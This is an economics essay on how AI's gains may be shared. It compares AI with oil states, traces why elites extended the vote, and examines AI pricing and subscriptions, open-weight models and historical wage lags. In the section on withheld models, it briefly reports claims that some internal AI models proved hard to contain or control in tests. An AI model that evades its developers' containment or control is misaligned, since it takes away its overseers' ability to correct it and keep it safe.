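Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of being overthrown. In the 1960s and 1970s, Oman's rulers faced an armed left-wing movement trying to remove them, and they built schools and clinics partly to win over its supporters. Across other oil-rich countries, organised movements like this raised secondary school enrolment by about 15 percentage points after 15 years, compared with oil states that faced no such threat, although the results for primary schools were mixed. Separatist revolts had no such effect, perhaps because better public services do little to satisfy people who want their own country.

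*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) cites Oman and Saudi Arabia as warnings about AI, and asserts that most people in such states live in abject poverty. Oman's record contradicts this. Many studies do find that oil states have worse schools and health than other countries with the same average income. But oil itself raises average income, so these studies compare oil states with countries that became equally rich in other ways. An oil state may do worse than those countries and still provide much more than it could have without oil.

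Norway had been a stable democracy for decades when a drilling company found a large oil field off its coast in 1969. The economist Steinar Holden, who advised Norway's finance ministry, emphasised that the country already had a capable civil service, working courts, a critical press and little corruption. Norway taxes oil profits at 78% and puts the state's oil income into a fund that Parliament created in 1990. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series that compares AI to oil, reports that the fund held more than $1.7 trillion by 2025, or over $300,000 per person (Drago and Laine, 2025). The government spends around 3% of the fund's value each year, mostly on the same public services that taxes pay for, and sends no cheques to citizens.

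Alaska does send its residents cheques. When companies found oil at Prudhoe Bay in 1968, Alaska had been an American state since 1959 and had elections and independent courts. The state sold drilling rights for $900 million the next year and soon spent the money, which made many Alaskans want to put later income out of politicians' reach. In 1976, a year before oil began to flow through the new pipeline, about two-thirds of voters approved a constitutional amendment that put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a permanent fund. Governor Jay Hammond wanted the fund to pay dividends so that voters would have a personal reason to protect it. The dividend was $1,000 when it was first paid in 1982 and $1,000 again in 2025, when that sum bought less than a third as much. A family of four would have received $4,000 in 2025, which is useful but far less than a wage.

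### Why elites extended the vote

Norwegians and Alaskans could demand a share because they already had the vote. In most countries, poorer people got the vote only after a richer minority agreed to give up some control. In Britain, for example, Parliament roughly doubled the electorate with the Reform Act of 1867 and extended the vote again in 1884.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that elites extended the vote to avoid revolution. Elites could have offered the poor money instead, but the poor had reason to doubt that the payments would continue. Suppose a revolution would leave the poor with an extra $30 a year each, and they are organised enough to revolt in only one year out of ten. An elite that pays them $40 in those years and nothing in between is offering an average of $4 a year. If the poor expect this, they will revolt while they can. The vote lets them choose a government that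 will keep taxing the rich after the danger has passed. In this example, an elected government that paid the poor $31 each every year would prevent the revolution, and the elite would keep far more than if it lost everything.

This model implies that a permanently organised working class might win payments without getting the vote, because it could renew its threat of revolution every year. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is one reason imperial Germany, which had Europe's strongest socialist movement, introduced pensions and health insurance before it became a democracy.

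The best British evidence comes from the winter of 1830–31, when farm labourers rioted and smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck, 2015) found that places close to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831. The Reform Act followed in 1832, but it gave the vote mainly to the middle class, so the labourers who had rioted got little from it.

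Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage?*, explain why elites might extend the vote even when nobody is threatening them. When few people can vote, politicians win by handing favours to small groups. This becomes too expensive with a larger electorate, so they compete by offering things that benefit everyone, such as clean water. Members of the elite who were getting few favours could therefore gain from extending the vote. British towns spent much more on water and sewers in the later nineteenth century, but fast-growing towns would have needed these even without a wider vote.

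Other historians point to competition between parties, which hoped to win the new voters' support, and to war. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men, and to many women over 30, in 1918, after millions of men had served in the army and women had taken over much of their work. Stanley Engerman and Kenneth Sokoloff argued that new western states in the United States had wide voting rights partly because they needed settlers. No single explanation fits every case, and fear of revolution is an especially weak explanation for why women got the vote.

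Advanced AI would weaken several of these motives. A government with automated weapons and factories would need fewer soldiers and settlers, and might fear revolt less. But political parties could still compete, and rich people would still want clean water.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue that AI could do to many countries what oil did to Equatorial Guinea. Their argument has four premises.

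1. AI will come to do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people.
2. Governments and companies look after people mainly because people make money for them or can threaten their power.
3. Once their money comes from AI, they will have no financial reason to pay for schools, wages or welfare.
4. AI will also make it easier to detect and defeat a revolt.

Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than oil's. An oil state still needs some workers, and it has reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. Neither would be true of a state with fully automated industry. They do not think the outcome is inevitable, and propose stronger democratic institutions and AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) adds that the damage could start early, because people and firms may stop paying for training in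 skills they expect AI to take over.

The first premise is about what AI can do, so the history of states cannot show whether it is true. Drago and Laine suggest that one warning sign would be governments relying much less on taxing people's pay and much more on taxing companies. In 2022 corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Norway shows that a government can show this warning sign and still look after its people. But Norway is a weak test of the argument, because most Norwegians have jobs and their taxes still matter to the state.

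History only partly supports the second premise. Governments built schools when industry needed educated workers, but they have also treated people badly because their labour was valuable. Britain tried to stop its best mechanics from leaving the country. In the American South, white landowners depended on Black workers, yet from 1890 onwards state governments took the vote away from most Black citizens. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904. Those who need people's work do not always share wealth or power with them.

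The small Gulf monarchies are a problem for both the second premise and the third. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work. They earn wages but have little claim on the oil money. Citizens, whose labour the state needs much less, receive free health care and education, and many hold well-paid government jobs. If AI's owners and the governments that tax them also shared according to citizenship, people in the few countries with leading AI companies could do well while workers elsewhere lost their jobs and received nothing.

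Alaska is the clearest counterexample to the third premise. It abolished its income tax in 1980 and for decades got most of its general revenue from oil, so it had little financial reason to care whether residents worked. It still paid for schools and sent everyone a dividend. But Alaskans, unlike the people of Equatorial Guinea, could vote, appeal to federal courts, or move to another state.

The history of oil also suggests that who gets the money first matters. Oil had no clear effect on democracy while foreign companies kept most of the profits, and the harm appeared when governments took over those companies. AI's profits currently go to private companies. A government that collected little from them would not become a rentier state, but it would also have little AI revenue to share.

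The fourth premise would matter most in dictatorships. If Eibl and Hertog are right, Oman's rulers shared because an organised movement frightened them, and a ruler with cheap surveillance and armed drones might have felt safe without sharing. Drago and Laine warn that a ruler who shares out of fear can stop once the danger passes. Acemoglu and Robinson think the vote solved this problem. Eibl and Hertog are more hopeful about dictatorships, because cutting welfare can provoke new opposition. But a state that could see and suppress any opposition would have less to fear from such cuts.

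### Whether voters could keep their share

One reply to Drago and Laine is that people in democracies would not need economic value to be heard, since a vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. The oil evidence mostly supports this. A 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies beforehand did not. Guyana, which held competitive elections but was much poorer than Norway, began producing oil in 2019. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll find that oil has not transformed its politics in the way the resource curse predicts, though the evidence covers only a few years.

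Drago and Laine accept that institutions helped Norway, but doubt institutions would be enough against AI. Their strongest reason is competition between countries, since a government that taxes AI heavily to support its people might fall behind one that spends the money on more computers. Norway can tax oil profits at 78% partly because nobody can move an oil field to another country. AI companies can build their next data centre abroad or shift their profits there, which would make it harder to finance a public wealth fund from AI. But they cannot move everything quickly, because data centres need power stations and skilled staff, and a government with a large market could also tax sales to its own citizens. The pressure would be weaker if the leading countries agreed on a minimum tax.

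Voters would probably have a stronger position if they secured their share before the money arrived, as Alaskans did in 1976. But their amendment protected the fund's savings and let elected officials decide the dividend. When oil prices fell and the state ran short of money in 2016, Governor Bill Walker cut the payment from about $2,050 to $1,022 per person. Three current and former state senators sued, and the following year Alaska's Supreme Court ruled that the state had no duty to pay a dividend unless the legislature set aside the money.

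## What AI costs now and who can use it

AI's owners have so far shared its benefits mostly through the product itself, which most users get free or for a small monthly fee. Alaska, by contrast, shares its oil money by sending cheques.

### How fast a given ability gets cheaper

Roodman and Bye estimated the 13-fold yearly fall in cost by tracking the cheapest model that could reach a given test score at each date. In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in doctoral-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Costs fell faster for mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than for puzzles based on games such as chess (7- to 10-fold). They also fell fastest when an ability was new, by 66% per quarter at first and 32% per quarter two years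 later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of ability, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

Other estimates vary widely. An earlier one from Epoch AI, the research organisation that published Roodman and Bye's work, put the fall in prices at 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. It measured the cost of completing a whole test rather than the price per token, so a model with cheap tokens could still be expensive if it needed ten times as many. It also found that prices fell faster for better models, by 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores on GPQA Diamond and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

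*The Price of Intelligence: A Quality-Adjusted Price Index for AI Services* (Zhu, 2026), which shares only its main title with Lehr and Restrepo's paper, reports a much smaller fall. Zhu collected about 21,000 posted prices for some 3,200 models and estimated how prices changed for models of equal ability. In the November revision, the estimated fall was about 40% a year, but Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen at all. The method is also sensitive to the choice of tests. In the first version, leaving out tests whose questions might have leaked into the models' training data hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it shifted the estimated price trend by almost as much as the entire revised estimate.

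These studies probably disagree so much because they describe different buyers. Roodman and Bye's figure applies to someone who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, while Zhu's reflects everything on sale. Suppose an AI service costs $1,000 a month today and a household can spend $20. At Roodman and Bye's rate, the household could afford the same service in about a year and a half. It would take about two years at Gundlach and colleagues' rates, and nearly eight at Zhu's.

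Nils Lehr, Restrepo's co-author, objected in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article that AI companies make large losses, so investors are paying for part of the price cuts. That is probably true, but a subsidy cannot explain most of a 13-fold fall in prices every year. If a company that used to charge its full cost now charges half, the subsidy explains one halving of the price, not a fall that repeats each year.

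Open-weight models provide a further check because their makers publish the files. Any firm with enough computers can offer these models, so competition should keep the price near the cost of running them. Gundlach and colleagues found that their prices fell almost as fast as those of other models. After allowing for cheaper chips, they estimated that better methods made AI about two-thirds cheaper each year.

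### Why the best AI can cost more while tokens get cheaper

The cost of running the most capable models rose over the same period, by 3- to 18-fold a year on Gundlach and colleagues' tests. The cost of a task is the price per token times the number of tokens, and the number of tokens has been growing fast. The invented figures below show how both trends can hold at once.

| Model | Price per million tokens | Tokens per question | Cost per question |
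|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's best | $10 | 2,000 | 2 cents |
| This year's best | $5 | 20,000 | 10 cents |
| This year's cheap model, as good as last year's best | $1 | 2,000 | 0.2 cents |

AI of last year's quality now costs a tenth of what it did then, but the price of the best AI has risen fivefold.

The newest models use more tokens partly because many write out long reasoning before they answer. Agents, which carry out a task in many steps, use far more because they reread files and check earlier results. At $5 per million tokens, an agent that used 20 million tokens on a day's programming would cost $100. A company that ran a thousand such agents for 250 working days a year would spend $25 million annually.

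The extra computing improves results. About half of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues measured on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending per test, though the share was much smaller for mathematics and programming. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run one version of o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that such costs may not last, because the price of a given level of capability keeps falling. Lower prices help people whose needs stay the same. A household that wants help with a tax return can wait a year for the price to drop, but a law firm may not be able to wait if its opponents already use the newest model.

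### What the plans cost

Households rarely see a price per token. They choose from a menu of plans instead.

| Plan | Usual price in 2026 | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Nothing | A small allowance of the better models, sometimes with advertisements |
| Low-cost | About $8 a month | A larger allowance, sometimes with advertisements |
| Basic | About $20 a month | Caps on the best models and on agents |
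| Premium | $100 to $200 a month | Much higher caps |
| Metered | A price per token | The bill grows with use |

Usage limits matter as much as prices. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, free users could send it ten messages every five hours before the service switched them to a smaller model. Earlier that year, Anthropic introduced a $200-a-month plan that allowed 20 times as much use as its $20 plan. People who could afford the larger plan and used all of it therefore paid half as much per unit of use.

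In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on its free plan and its $8 Go plan. Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising, has tested subscription plans at $7.99 to $19.99 a month, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers*. In May Google cut the price of its most expensive plan from $250 to $200.

OpenAI launched its first subscription at $20 a month in February 2023, and basic plans still cost about that much. As costs have fallen, subscribers have received better models rather than lower bills. Yumei Dou, an AI investor quoted in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026), thinks flat subscriptions are under pressure because customers regard the services as close substitutes, which holds the price down, while each customer uses more and more. A company could respond by tightening its usage caps, which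 would raise the price per unit of use without changing the monthly fee.

Some companies charge less in poorer countries. OpenAI introduced its ChatGPT Go subscription in India in August 2025 at 399 rupees a month, less than $5, and in November began offering new users a free year. Unlike Ford with the Model T, an AI company can serve customers in Delhi without shipping them anything.

### Who pays, and how long they stay

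The most detailed evidence on paying customers comes from *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), which used anonymised card records covering 174 million American consumers and 114 billion transactions from January 2021 to April 2026. In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers paid OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. This included 2.4% who paid OpenAI and 0.5% who paid Anthropic, with some people paying both. Nearly all of these customers had basic plans that cost $30 a month or less.

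Other sources give similar figures for the share of households that pay for AI. *A handful of American households pay for AI* (Bisaha, 2026) puts it at 3%. *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* (CBS News) cites PNC Bank data that put it at about 2%, up roughly 155% in a year.

The records leave out a lot of AI use. Nordqvist (2026) explains in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* that they do not cover free users or business accounts. They may also miss subscriptions that people buy through Apple's or Google's app stores. The researchers kept only months in which a consumer made at least 20 transactions, to be more confident of seeing each person's main card, and this reduced the sample to 82 million people. One of the researchers, Vincent Yao, is a paid consultant to Fiserv, the payments company that supplied the data, but says that Fiserv did not direct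 the study.

People who earned more than $200,000 a year were 1.7 times as likely to pay for AI as those who earned less than $50,000, and people under 55 were 1.8 times as likely as older people. The income gap in paying is modest given that the richer group earned at least four times as much. But the 1.7 figure counts a $20 subscription and a $200 one equally, so it does not show how much more AI richer customers buy.

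Customers also leave quickly. Depending on the company, 20% to 45% were still paying after a year. According to the paper's monthly figures, reported by Faisal (2026) in *Harvard Study*, OpenAI kept 77% of its first-time subscribers after one month, 55% after six and about 45% after twelve, while Anthropic kept about 30% for a year. Netflix and Spotify kept roughly 70% in the same data. PNC found that AI subscriptions were "getting stickier", which could be true even if most customers still leave within a year.

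Many customers who left went to a competitor. Egan and colleagues found that switching rose when a company released a major new model. Fewer people were paying for several services at once, probably because each service could now do most of what the others could.

Someone who pays for both ChatGPT and Claude may find each useful for different things, or may just like AI in general. Egan and colleagues followed the same consumers over time and built a model of demand that separates these explanations. They found that people differ greatly in how much they want AI, but much less in which company they want it from. The model also implies that customers are very sensitive to price. According to Faisal, a 10% price rise would cut demand by 46%.

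If sales fall by about 4.6% for each 1% rise in price, Lerner's rule implies a price only about 28% above marginal cost. On a $20 subscription, the company would keep about $4.35 a month towards training and other fixed costs. This calculation is rough because the rule strictly applies to small price changes by a company with one product, but it shows that such a company would have little power over price.

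Egan and colleagues conclude that consumers will capture "a large share of the surplus" unless the quality of the models diverges substantially. This supports Andreessen's prediction about what AI companies will do in a free market, but it does not show that consumers would be safe without competition. If people care a lot about having AI and little about who supplies it, they will readily leave a company that raises its price, as long as they can switch to another. A sole seller could charge them based on how much they value AI itself, which is much more than they value any particular supplier.

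The study also covers only part of the market. Consumer subscriptions brought in about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026 but only about 20% of Anthropic's. A business that has built its software around one model, or that needs particular security controls, may find it harder to switch than someone with a chatbot subscription.

### What free AI is worth to its users

Most people who use AI pay nothing, so revenue is a poor measure of how much they benefit. In an article excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI gave Americans a consumer surplus of about $97 billion in 2024. The four leading sellers took in about $7 billion in revenue from it in the United States. Even if all of that had been profit, users would have received about 93% of the combined $104 billion.

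Researchers usually estimate such a surplus by asking how much money people would accept to give something up. Someone who would have to be paid $50 to go without free AI for a month gets $50 of surplus from it that month. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* used this method for AI and for everyday products in July 2026.

The method can exaggerate the benefit because people tend to demand more for giving up something they have than they would pay to get it. It can also exaggerate the benefit when people use AI to compete with each other. A student might demand $100 to give up AI because everyone else in the class has it, yet be no worse off if the whole class gave it up. If much of the surplus comes from competitive uses like this, adding up individual answers overstates what AI has done for people as a group.

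The surplus, estimated at $97 billion, came to a little under $300 for each American in 2024, but people received it as help with writing, studying and programming, not as money they could spend on rent. Investors, advertisers and paying customers currently cover the cost of serving free users, and a company that needed to make a profit could lower the free allowance or show more advertisements.

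### Use across incomes and countries

Consumer Edge's *AI goes mainstream as adoption doubles yet the income spread widens* reports that the share of cardholders paying for AI roughly doubled in a year. The share grew in every income and age group, but higher-income and younger people were ahead. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled.

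The gap between countries is wider, though the figures are older. Microsoft estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North, its term for a group of mostly rich countries, used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the Global South. Both shares rose from the first half of the year, but the gap grew from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points.

Differences in how heavily people use AI are greater still. In August 2025 Anthropic found that Singapore used Claude about 4.6 times as much as its working-age population would predict, while India used it about 0.3 times as much and Nigeria 0.2 times. Claude is only one service, and a relatively expensive one, so these figures probably overstate the gap for AI as a whole. OpenAI and academic researchers found that year that ChatGPT use was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest,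 though from a much lower base.

AI has reached poorer countries quickly, but people there use it much less than people in richer countries do, much as Comin and Mestieri found for earlier technologies. It has spread faster than most earlier technologies because people could use it on phones and networks they already had, but people without those can't use even a free chatbot.

### Whether a price war closes the gap

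In September 2026 several companies cut their prices within days of one another. Mills (2026) reported in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* that Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4.7 on a Monday and promoted its performance for the price. Competitors' new models erased much of that advantage within 24 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna cost its top business customers 50% less than the previous versions, and Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 cost around 40% less to run than Opus 5. Earlier that month, DeepSeek had released V4.1 Flash, a cheaper model that it said beat its previous best model on several tests.

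Customers used more AI as it got cheaper. Mills cites a report from the trading firm Citadel Securities, which found that total spending on AI was rising as token prices fell. If the price halves and spending still rises, use must have more than doubled. Large customers can therefore have bigger bills despite lower prices, because they use much more AI.

Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, expects a "token divide" that falling prices will not close. Suppose a tenant spends $1 on AI to prepare for a court case and the landlord spends $100. If the price of AI falls by 90% and both still spend the same amounts, each gets ten times as much AI, but the landlord still gets 100 times as much as the tenant.

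How much this matters depends on the task. Gundlach and colleagues assume a relationship in which each tenfold increase in computing improves a model's odds of a right answer by about the same factor, so extra spending matters less once a model is already very reliable. In simplified form,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × log₁₀(S / c)

where p is the chance of a right answer, S is spending, c is the price of computing, and a and b depend on the task. Suppose b is 1 and the tenant's $1 gives a 50% chance of a right answer. The landlord's $100 then gives 88%. After a tenfold fall in price, the chances are 73% and 95%, and after another they are 88% and 98%. The gap shrinks from 38 percentage points to 10.

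Wheeler's warning is therefore too pessimistic for tasks with a fixed standard, such as explaining a lease or checking whether two medicines interact. A cheap model can eventually do these almost as well as an expensive one. In a lawsuit, however, the tenant has to beat the landlord's argument, which gets harder as the landlord's AI improves. The same is true of applying for a scarce job or trading shares. Public funding for basic access, as Frazier proposes, would help most with fixed-standard tasks. For competitive tasks such as lawsuits, a court might have to limit how much AI the richer side could use, or give the poorer side more.

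### Models that anyone can run

Open-weight models put some limit on what the leading companies can charge. They have typically cost about 90% less than closed models of similar ability. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed models by a few months to a year. In November 2025, open-weight models offered the best value at low and medium prices on the GPQA Diamond benchmark, while closed models had most of the highest scores. The best open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese and still some months behind the best closed models.

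If the gap is nine months, a company can charge a large premium only for abilities its models gained in the past nine months. Anyone who can make do with an older model has a cheap alternative. Businesses do switch. Mills reported that use of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash rose by 172% in a week on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, and that it became the most popular model there.

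This supports Zhang's reply to the DeepSeek engineer, at least for everyday uses. But although the files are free, the largest open-weight models need machines that few households could afford, so most people have to rent the machines from a company. DeepSeek also has no obligation to keep publishing its models. A company that is behind can win customers by giving its model away, but it might want to charge for the same model if it took the lead.

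### Models that money could not buy

A low price does not help people if the model's owner will not sell them access. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was much better than earlier models at breaking into computer systems. The company first gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

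Anthropic said it limited access as a protective measure, and the limit on that class of model lasted about two months. An Epoch AI review in June found that the danger was at least partly real. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, although its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. Still, the organisations Anthropic selected had a head start on security over those it left out.

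The US government imposed the next limit in June, when it placed security-related export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had announced together. It lifted them on June 30. The controls lasted less than a month, far less time than Britain's ban on exporting spinning machines or the deliberate errors in civilian GPS. But even a short ban can have lasting effects. A foreign company that has lost access once has good reason to keep an open-weight model as a backup, because no government can easily take back files the company already holds.

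A third limit, which has no end date, is that AI companies may keep their strongest models for internal use. Axios reported on November 24 that OpenAI and Anthropic had models far more powerful than any they sold, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. It also reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models internal. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company did not make the model safe.

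These reasons are protective too, but outsiders would struggle to tell a company that withholds a model for safety from one that does so to get ahead, because in both cases the company's researchers can use the model and its customers can't. Access to the model is an advantage because AI now does much of the programming at these companies, and Stewart reported that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding was rising rapidly. If the unreleased models speed up research, withholding them could start the feedback loop that Korinek and Vipra described, even if nobody intended it. Price indexes leave these models out. Egan and colleagues say that the leading companies' models have converged in quality, but this can apply only to models that customers can buy.

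## Who received the gains from past technologies

Low prices and free plans give AI's users part of its surplus. With earlier technologies, buyers usually ended up with most of the surplus, but some workers waited decades for their pay to catch up.

### The 2.2% that innovators kept

William Nordhaus, who compiled the price histories of light and computing, estimated that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the surplus from new technology between 1948 and 2001 (*Who Gains from Innovation?*, NBER, 2004). He counted only "Schumpeterian profits", meaning profits above the normal return for investing money and taking risks.

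Using American data on productivity and profits, Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 7% of the surplus at first. He judged that these profits then shrank by about 20% a year as patents expired, rivals copied the idea, or someone invented something better. If the benefit to society lasts indefinitely, a simple formula combines the two numbers:

lifetime share = α × ρ / (ρ + λ)

Here α is the share kept at first, λ is the yearly rate at which profits erode, and ρ is the discount rate, which sets how much less a later dollar counts than an earlier one. With α at 7% and λ at 20%, a discount rate of about 9% gives 2.2%.

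Suppose an invention saves society $100 a year forever. Its inventor keeps $7 of the savings in the first year, and that amount falls by 20% each year. At a discount rate of 9%, the total savings are worth about $1,211 today, and the inventor's share about $26.

Even if the inventor's share never eroded, it would be only 7%, so the low initial share matters more than the erosion. An AI company might start with a much larger share. If it kept half the surplus from a new model at first, but competition halved its profit every nine months, its lifetime share would be about 4.5%. If no rival ever caught up, it would keep 50%. Nordhaus's estimate comes from an economy in which other firms could usually copy or improve on an invention, so it is weak evidence of what a permanent sole owner of AGI would keep.

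The share of the gains that producers keep also varies between industries. Weather forecasters rely on knowledge that anyone can use, so nearly all the benefit of better forecasting goes to the public. Drug companies with strong patents may keep much of the value of their medicines, at least until the patents expire.

Nordhaus used his estimate to explain the rise and fall of internet shares around 2000. The value of computer, software and telecommunications companies had risen by about $6 trillion in five years. That would have made sense if the companies could keep about 90% of the surplus from their faster innovation. At the rates Nordhaus estimated for the whole economy, the increase should have been about $400 billion. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus 2005) blamed the bubble on investors who thought like an alchemist who learns to turn lead into gold and expects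 to sell it at today's price, even though the price will fall once others learn to do the same. High share prices for AI companies show that investors expect large profits, but investors also expected large profits from internet shares and were badly wrong.

### What the estimate leaves out

The free-market think tank AEI has used the 2.2% figure to answer politicians who call billionaires freeloaders. But even a small average share can produce enormous fortunes, because important ideas create so much surplus. A post on the economics website Econlib contrasts Bill Gates, who kept a noticeable part of the surplus from his ideas, with Tim Berners-Lee, who kept almost none of the surplus from inventing the World Wide Web.

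The definition of normal profit is a bigger problem. An earlier post, Econlib (2004), pointed out that corporate profits were only about 10% to 15% of American GDP, and that much of this was an ordinary return on buildings and equipment. That left little for Nordhaus to attribute to innovation, and the post suggested giving a range instead of a single estimate.

Schumpeterian profit excludes the ordinary return that owners earn on their capital. If companies spent $1 trillion on data centres and earned a normal 10% on them, the owners would receive $100 billion a year in such returns. AI could therefore move much income from workers to the owners of computers while innovators' measured share stayed at 2%. This makes Nordhaus's figure weak evidence about how national income divides between capital and labour, although it is good evidence about how much inventors keep.

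Some of the other 97.8% goes to businesses rather than households, because businesses also buy new technology. A law firm that saves money with better software may lower its fees or keep the savings as profit. Consumers receive the gain only if competition among law firms forces fees down.

Nordhaus's data also end in 2001, before smartphones and before Google or Facebook went public. Later studies have mostly measured the return on research spending, a broader measure of private gain because it includes normal profit. *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (Okumura, 2026) estimates that research by American firms with patents brings society 6.24 times as much as it brings the firm, so the firm receives about 16% of the total. An older method gives a ratio of 2.62 for the same economy, or about 38%, mainly because it credits the innovator with the sales that its rivals lose.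 Estimates from a 2019 study by Brian Lucking and colleagues, which Okumura cites, imply about 24%.

Although none of these percentages is directly comparable with 2.2%, the innovating firm gets less than half of the gains under every method. Much of the rest goes to other firms that learn from the research.

The nearest equivalent for AI comes from surveys of what it is worth to users. In April 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab estimated that Americans were getting $172 billion a year of surplus from generative AI. Consumers worldwide had paid its leading sellers about $14.2 billion in 2025. The researchers considered this consistent with Nordhaus's finding, though revenue is not profit and the revenue figure excludes sales to businesses. By July, the estimated surplus had risen to $183 billion. The increase came from new users, because the lab found that the value per user had fallen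 slightly since March.

Some users gain much more of this surplus than others. In March, users would have wanted an average of $124.50 to give up AI for a month, but half would have accepted about $11. About 12% refused even $500, the highest offer. People who used AI often valued it much more than people who rarely did, while income made little difference. A large total surplus is therefore a poor guide to what AI is worth to a typical user.

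### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that English industrialists were growing rich on the misery of their workers. Allen (2009) used the term "Engels' pause" for a period in which British workers produced much more but earned little more. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, while the average real wage (adjusted for the cost of living) rose by 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

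| Period | Yearly growth in output per worker | Yearly growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

From 1780 to 1900, output per worker grew about 2.8-fold and wages about 2.5-fold, so wages nearly caught up. But someone who started work in 1800 saw no growth in average wages for thirty years. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth, then returned to its old level by about 1900. The yearly return on capital rose from near 10% to more than 20%.

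Some workers did far worse than average. Handloom weavers' pay fell by more than half in the early nineteenth century as more people crowded into the trade, and power looms later took over most of the remaining work.

Historians disagree about the figures. Gregory Clark, who traced builders' pay over eight centuries in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (2005), thinks wages grew faster and output more slowly than Allen says. He estimates that output per person rose by only 29% between 1760 and 1860, compared with the more widely accepted 73%, and that workers gained more from the industrial revolution than capitalists did.

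Allen replied that Clark's price index had improved some parts of the older one and made others worse, and that an index using the best parts of both stays close to the older one. He also argued that Clark had overestimated national income in 1801 by using the rents on new leases, which were rising faster than the average rent. Overestimating income in 1801 makes later growth look slower. Even Clark's wage series contains a pause in wage growth, though a smaller one.

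Nicholas Crafts's *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* raised a more serious difficulty. It found that wages lagged behind output when adjusted for the prices of what workers bought, but much less when adjusted for the prices of what they made. Cloth got cheaper while food and housing stayed expensive, so a wage could buy more cloth without buying more bread. On Crafts's figures, labour's share of national income changed little. Allen's own calculation, at the prices of the time, shows a modest fall from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841.

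The evidence that living standards lagged behind output is therefore stronger than the evidence that capitalists took the difference. Allen also did not adjust for a longer working year, so output per worker may have risen partly because people worked more days.

### Why wages caught up

Allen attributes the lag of wages behind output to a shortage of capital in Britain. New technology created demand for machines, and for houses and roads in the growing towns. Firms could not easily substitute workers for capital or capital for workers. He put the elasticity of substitution at about 0.2, which means that if wages rose by 10% relative to the cost of capital, firms would increase capital per worker by only about 2%. Scarce capital earned high profits, and its owners invested part of them. By the middle of the nineteenth century they had built enough capital to match the new technology, and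 wages began to rise with output.

Allen's simulation based on this account reproduced the pause and the date when it ended. He had fitted his model to the shares of national income in 1770 and 1860 but not to the years between, so the match is evidence for the model. The pause disappeared when he removed population growth from the simulation, because there were fewer new workers to equip. But population growth cannot be the whole explanation, because Britain's population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising strongly.

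Other historians blame the pause on bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food prices high until 1846. They credit cheap American grain with part of the later recovery. Allen's model produces the two phases without any of these factors, which suggests they were not the main cause. They surely affected what workers could afford in particular years, though.

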